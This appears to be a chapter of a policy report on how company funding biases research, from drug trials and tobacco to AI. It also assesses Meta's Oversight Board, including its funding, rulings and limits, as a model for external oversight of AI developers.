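The best evidence on company funding comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and favorable overall conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). If 60 of every 100 independent studies endorsed a treatment, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference.

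The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the usual quality checks don't detect.

Part of the gap probably arises because companies know their products and test the promising ones. But that cannot explain the results of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, which Stephan Heres and colleagues examined in 2006. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of 33 company-sponsored studies, so different trials of the same two drugs often had opposite winners. A company can get this result honestly, by testing a rival's drug at an unhelpful dose or measuring the outcome on which its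 own drug does best.

### The tobacco industry's research council

Tobacco companies used research funding far more cynically. In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for independent research into the link. The body they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over four decades. A board of scientists chose most of the grants, and many recipients did sound work on subjects such as the genetics of cancer. The companies could then cite the ongoing research as proof that the science was unsettled. Their lawyers also selected "special projects" that bypassed the board and could help in court.

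The Council closed under the tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with the states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used the Council as part of a decades-long fraud.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero found that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of other reviews, although all the reviewers could read the same published studies. This gap is much larger than the one in drug research, perhaps because a reviewer has more freedom than a trial's statistician. Policy papers are more like reviews than trials, so this is an uncomfortable precedent for think tanks.

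Several leaders of AI developers publicly call their own product dangerous, which is at least one important difference from tobacco companies. But the Council had a scientific board, reputable grantees and real discoveries, and it still served its funders by directing attention away from the harms of smoking, so similar safeguards may not be enough for research funded by AI developers.

### What researchers have measured in AI

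*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, explicitly compares technology companies' funding of academic research to the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and résumés of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to large technology companies. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could establish had received money from such a company. The paper does not show that these researchers reached different conclusions from their peers, and the four universities are not typical.

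*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) covered more papers than earlier studies, about 49,800 from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers were three times as likely as papers with other funding to become highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another. Companies may fund stronger researchers to begin with, but even then their money supports the work that other people build on.

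Evidence on which questions researchers study is more relevant to policy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. It found that company research concentrated on pre-release alignment and testing, and paid less attention to problems that appear when models are in use. The neglected subjects included medical and financial applications, addictive features and copyright.

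*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a January 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, comes closest to tracing the influence of outside funding. It reported that about half the social media papers in top journals had authors with ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these papers did not disclose the ties. Research with such ties tended to focus on topics other than the effects of platforms' own design.

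These studies show that company funding is widespread and is associated with different choices of subject. Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of AI policy research done with company funding and without it on the same question, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs.

### How funding works on policy research

Such a comparison would be difficult. A drug trial has a treatment, a comparison group and an outcome, so a reader can tell which result the sponsor wanted. A paper that recommends licensing advanced models might hurt a large developer by adding costs, or help it by keeping out competitors. Anthropic and Meta could easily want opposite conclusions. Counting "favorable" papers would therefore mislead unless someone first worked out what each funder stood to gain.

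Selective publication is also harder to detect. A think tank can abandon a draft on AI liability without leaving a public record, whereas drug companies had to register their trials with the US drug regulator. Those records allowed Erick Turner and colleagues to measure selective publication of antidepressant trials in 2008. The regulator judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and companies published all but one of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

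Funders' influence over which questions get studied is the finding that applies most easily to policy research, and it probably matters more there. A biased clinical trial can still answer the question patients have, but if no one funds work on whether developers should pay for the disruption they cause, legislators get no answer.

Self-censorship and dependence on grant renewal usually go together. New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation by 2017. In June of that year, Barry Lynn, who led the think tank's work on monopolies, praised a European fine against Google. New America parted with his whole team within months. Its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said that Lynn had failed to work openly with colleagues and that Google had not influenced the decision. But in an earlier email about a conference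 critical of Google, she had asked him to consider how he was "imperiling funding for others." Managers who worry about the next grant can discourage criticism without any threat from the funder. The episode may also have made researchers elsewhere more cautious.

### Safeguards, and where they exist

Researchers with an endowment don't have to fear losing their next grant. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which began in 2014, was endowed by Eric Horvitz, then a senior Microsoft researcher, and Mary Horvitz. Meta's Oversight Board also draws on money that the company has placed in a trust. An endowment in the funder's own shares offers much less protection, because it gives grantees a stake in the company's success. The OpenAI Foundation can afford more grants if OpenAI prospers, and the same is true of Anthropic's fund if Anthropic prospers.

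Pooled funding works best when the funders have different interests. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980 with roughly equal funding from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its directors come from outside the industry, and separate committees choose the research and review the results. Industry had attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, upheld the link. The institute survived, probably because both sides needed findings that the other would accept. The AI Safety Fund has several contributors, but the corporate ones are all developers. The Alignment Project is closer to the Health Effects Institute because a government institute selects the research, though ministers who want AI investment are not neutral either.

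A randomized experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues report working with the environmental regulator there to test a different system at about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central pool paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment doesn't show which of the three changes mattered most. The White House accord appears to include none of them, although a standards body could adopt all three without a new law.

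Independent selection panels are easier to arrange, but the tobacco council had one. A panel can judge proposals fairly without having any say over which subjects the funder will pay for. It protects the public better if it also sets the research agenda.

Some evidence from medicine supports registering studies in advance. Kaplan and Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large, publicly funded heart disease trials published before 2000 had shown a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after registration became standard. Other practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration suits studies that test a prediction, such as whether a chatbot improves workers' output, much better than it suits essays on how to regulate chatbots.

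For its study of the 2020 US election, Meta guaranteed 17 outside academics the right to publish. They registered their analyses, took no pay from the company and had the final say over the content of the main papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whom the project invited to observe it, concluded in 2023 that the work was trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could only ask about information they knew the company had. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which may have made its ordinary news feed look less harmful than it was.

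## External boards paid for by the company: Meta and Google

Meta has given one outside body, its Oversight Board, the power to order it to restore or remove a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. The academics who studied Facebook's role in the 2020 election could publish their findings but could not make Meta do anything.

Meta announced its plan for an external board in 2018, when it was in serious trouble. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and investigators had linked Facebook to violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The board began work in 2020 and now has about 20 members from around the world.

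### The trust and the members

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, which owns the company that employs the board's staff. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Reuters reports that in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 a further $13 million. Meta can't take back money it has put into the trust, but it can decide not to add more, so the board becomes less secure as the next payment approaches.

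Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to pick the other early members. The board now recruits its own members, as one of its founders explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Under the charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how that member decided a case. Meta appoints the trustees but cannot amend the charter without their agreement and the board's. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's safety committee has all of these protections.

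### One case, from appeal to outcome

The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which has seven days to carry them out. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but it may reject them. A case from Cambodia involved both a ruling and policy recommendations.

In a January 2023 speech, Hun Sen, then the prime minister, told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes that they could choose between the courts and a bat. A video of the speech on his Facebook page drew about 600,000 views. After several users reported it, Meta's specialists concluded that it broke the rule against inciting violence, but they left it up as newsworthy. One of those users appealed to the board, and Meta also referred the case. On June 29 the board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

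Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the board, recalled in the podcast episode *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members feared Hun Sen would shut down Cambodia's internet or expel Facebook. Meta removed the video anyway. Cambodia's government barred the board's members from the country and told Facebook's representative to leave. In August, Meta declined to suspend Hun Sen's accounts.

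Meta complied with the binding part of the decision, even though doing so put its business in Cambodia at risk. But the video had already been up for more than five months. Cambodia also held its election in July, before Meta had to respond to the recommendation that would have kept Hun Sen off Facebook during the campaign.

### Who does the counting

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026) reports that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta had fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

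That count is generous. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reached 74% of 317 recommendations by including those still in progress and those that Meta said it already followed. The Board's homepage (2024) gives 60%, apparently of an older total, and mentions only recommendations that Meta has implemented or is working on. Including unfinished work makes a large difference. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta's appendix covers 89 of them and labels 21 complete and 49 in progress. It probably omits many that Meta finished earlier, so the overall completion rate should be higher than 21 in 89.

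The homepage gives no total for overturned decisions. In 2021 the board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 rulings. It has since added "summary" decisions, for cases in which Meta reversed its own decision after the board picked them. If these count as overturned, the overturn rate will overstate how often the board made Meta do something it opposed. The rate is also weak evidence of Meta's overall accuracy, because the board chooses its cases and received more than a million appeals in 2021.

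Yoshino joined the board wanting to know whether its rulings were binding, but now thinks its recommendations have achieved more. Many rulings corrected mistakes that Meta would have admitted if anyone there had looked properly, while a recommendation can change how Meta treats millions of posts. Yoshino has an interest in this view because he is a board member. But Klonick, a law professor who watched Meta set up the board, said that senior executives who had once tried to kill it had come to value its advice.

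### The suspension of Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not allow an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and accused it of trying to avoid its responsibilities by handing over a case it had not really decided. Facebook set the suspension at two years and let Trump return in early 2023.

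The ruling made Facebook set an end date and explain its rules on public figures. It also showed two limits on the board's power. Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether its own design had amplified Trump's posts. The board recommended a full review of Facebook's contribution to the false claim that the election was stolen. Facebook agreed only in part, and pointed to the study by outside academics that it was already supporting.

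### January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, loosened its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. These changes affected far more speech than all the board's rulings combined, and Meta did not need the board's consent to make any of them.

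The board at first welcomed the new approach to fact-checking. In April, after looking at the changes more closely, it said Meta had announced them hastily and had not disclosed whether it had assessed the risks to human rights. It ordered Meta to remove three posts from the previous summer's anti-immigrant riots in Britain, but could only recommend that Meta study the effects of the new rules.

Meta later asked for the board's advice on expanding Community Notes abroad. In March 2026, the board replied that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checking, according to CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026). By September, Meta was planning to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries. The board saw benefits for free expression but again warned against dropping independent fact-checks, FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported. The board's advice may be part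 of why Meta planned a test, which is more cautious than a full launch, but Meta still decided whether to go ahead.

### AI-generated posts

The board has had more success with AI-generated content. In February 2024 it ruled on a video of President Biden edited to make an innocent gesture look like groping. The board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up, because Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had never said. But it called the rule incoherent and urged Meta to label altered media more widely. Meta took this advice, which was not binding, and began labeling more widely a few months later.

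The Oversight Board's more recent rulings have been stricter. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* also lists a 2026 reversal over a sexualized AI video. Such rulings take months, but anyone with the right software can make another fake in minutes.

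### The board's position in 2026

Meta told members of the Oversight Board that it might stop funding the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Platformer's sources said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and planned further cuts, that staff expected layoffs, and that Meta was referring fewer cases to the board.

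In the board's own, more positive announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases. The new money was the $13 million that Reuters reported, and Meta had yet to transfer part of the funding for 2028, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. If the earlier promise of $30 million a year runs through 2027 and the new money is for 2028, the board's annual funding will fall by more than half.

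The board shows little sign of softening its criticism despite its dependence on Meta. In June it questioned whether Meta gave users due process before banning their accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October its co-chairs criticized Meta for removing posts about the Brazilian election and the "No Kings" protests against Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). The members have kept their independence so far, but Meta could still weaken the board by making it smaller and sending it less work.

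### Google's council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) said the council's eight members would consider hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions afterward. The members included a behavioral economist, a philosopher, a former deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

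Employees objected to James because of her views on gay and transgender people. Time reported that hundreds had signed a petition for her removal, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reported that thousands had circulated it. The choice of a drone executive also revived concerns about military work, a year after the protests over Project Maven. Alessandro Acquisti, the economist, declined to serve. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it, by adding a note to the top of the original blog post.

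Nothing prevented Google from closing the council. It had no charter, no money of its own and no published terms of appointment, and it had apparently not yet met. Its members had no decisions to defend, and no users relied on them. The employees had asked Google to remove only James, but no one outside management had the authority to decide whether she should stay or to choose a replacement. Keeping her would have prolonged the revolt and removing her would have angered conservatives, so closing the whole council was probably the easiest option.

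Meta could not end the Oversight Board in this way. It would have to wait for the money to run out or openly break its word. But a user who wins a case probably could not sue if Meta ignored the ruling, so the board depends on Meta's fear of embarrassment. According to Yoshino, Meta has never defied a binding ruling.

### Should AI developers have a board like Meta's?

Several of the board's members think so. Yoshino and Lemos propose outside bodies that would make specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, they want irrevocable funding, members from around the world who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause, and public replies from the company to both rulings and recommendations. In October 2026 the Oversight Board made its case directly to developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

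The members have an interest in finding new work for a board that may lose its only funder. No AI company had publicly accepted the offer by July, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Other social media companies had turned the board down before. Yoshino said this was because they saw it as Meta's creature and worried about confidentiality, did not want a competitor to get the credit, and could read its published opinions for free. Klonick added that none of them had been in as much trouble as Meta. Yoshino now thinks a board should have several funders from the start, and expects AI companies to create one only after a disaster.

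The EU's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to deal in good faith with certified bodies that settle disputes with users, something persuasion had not achieved. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and hears cases about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its decisions aren't binding, but platforms can't opt out of the system.

How well Meta's model would suit an AI developer depends on the decision.

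| Decision | Does it resemble an appeal about a post? |
|---|---|
| Banning a user's account | Yes. One person has lost something that the company can give back |
| Refusing to write a political satire | Partly. The user can complain, but the model may answer differently tomorrow |
| Making a false accusation about someone | Partly. The victim may never see it, and the model may repeat it to others |
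| Weakening a safety policy | No. It is closer to Meta's changes of January 2025 |
| Training or releasing a model | No. Someone has to judge the danger before there is a victim to appeal |

Account bans would be the easiest place to start. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) want users to be able to object to a chatbot's harmful answers, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They add that a chatbot must not reproduce material the company has removed. That is harder than deleting a post, because the company may have to retrain the model or add a filter that could also block legitimate answers. A useful ruling would therefore have to cover a type of answer, but Meta's board can only give advice on questions that broad.

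Outsiders can examine some of these questions without the company's help. In July 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models with requests such as satirizing leaders or writing protest material. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used models were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict speech. The developers did not have to respond, but a board operating under Meta's terms could have required them to answer publicly.

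Appeals are a poor way to control the release of a dangerous model. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, had a board exactly like Meta's when it released the model that can help an intruder break into corporate networks. The board would have nothing to review until someone complained. Meta's board hears appeals only from people with accounts, so the companies whose networks were attacked could not appeal unless they were Alder's customers. A ruling against Alder months later could not undo the break-ins, and if Alder had published the model's weights, the company could not recall the copies. The Just Security article supports the Meta model but also calls case-by-case review too slow for AI and argues for a board that can act before harm occurs.

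An external board overseeing AI releases would need access to unpublished test results, staff who could interpret them, and a contractual right to delay a release during its review. It could not publish all its reasons, because a full account of a security flaw would help attackers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, but its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. Meta's experience with its Oversight Board is more useful on how to appoint and protect outside members than on what they should decide. Meta gave the board binding power over individual posts but kept control of policy. An AI developer that copied this division would let outsiders overrule it on a banned account or a bad answer, but not on whether to train or release a model.

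Even a limited board could do harm if it gave a company reputational cover. Yoshino asked about this before he joined, because he didn't want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He says he has seen no evidence that the board delayed regulation, and the Digital Services Act passed after the board began work. That is some reassurance about Europe, where lawmakers were already determined to act, but less about the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law and nobody can tell whether it would have without the board.
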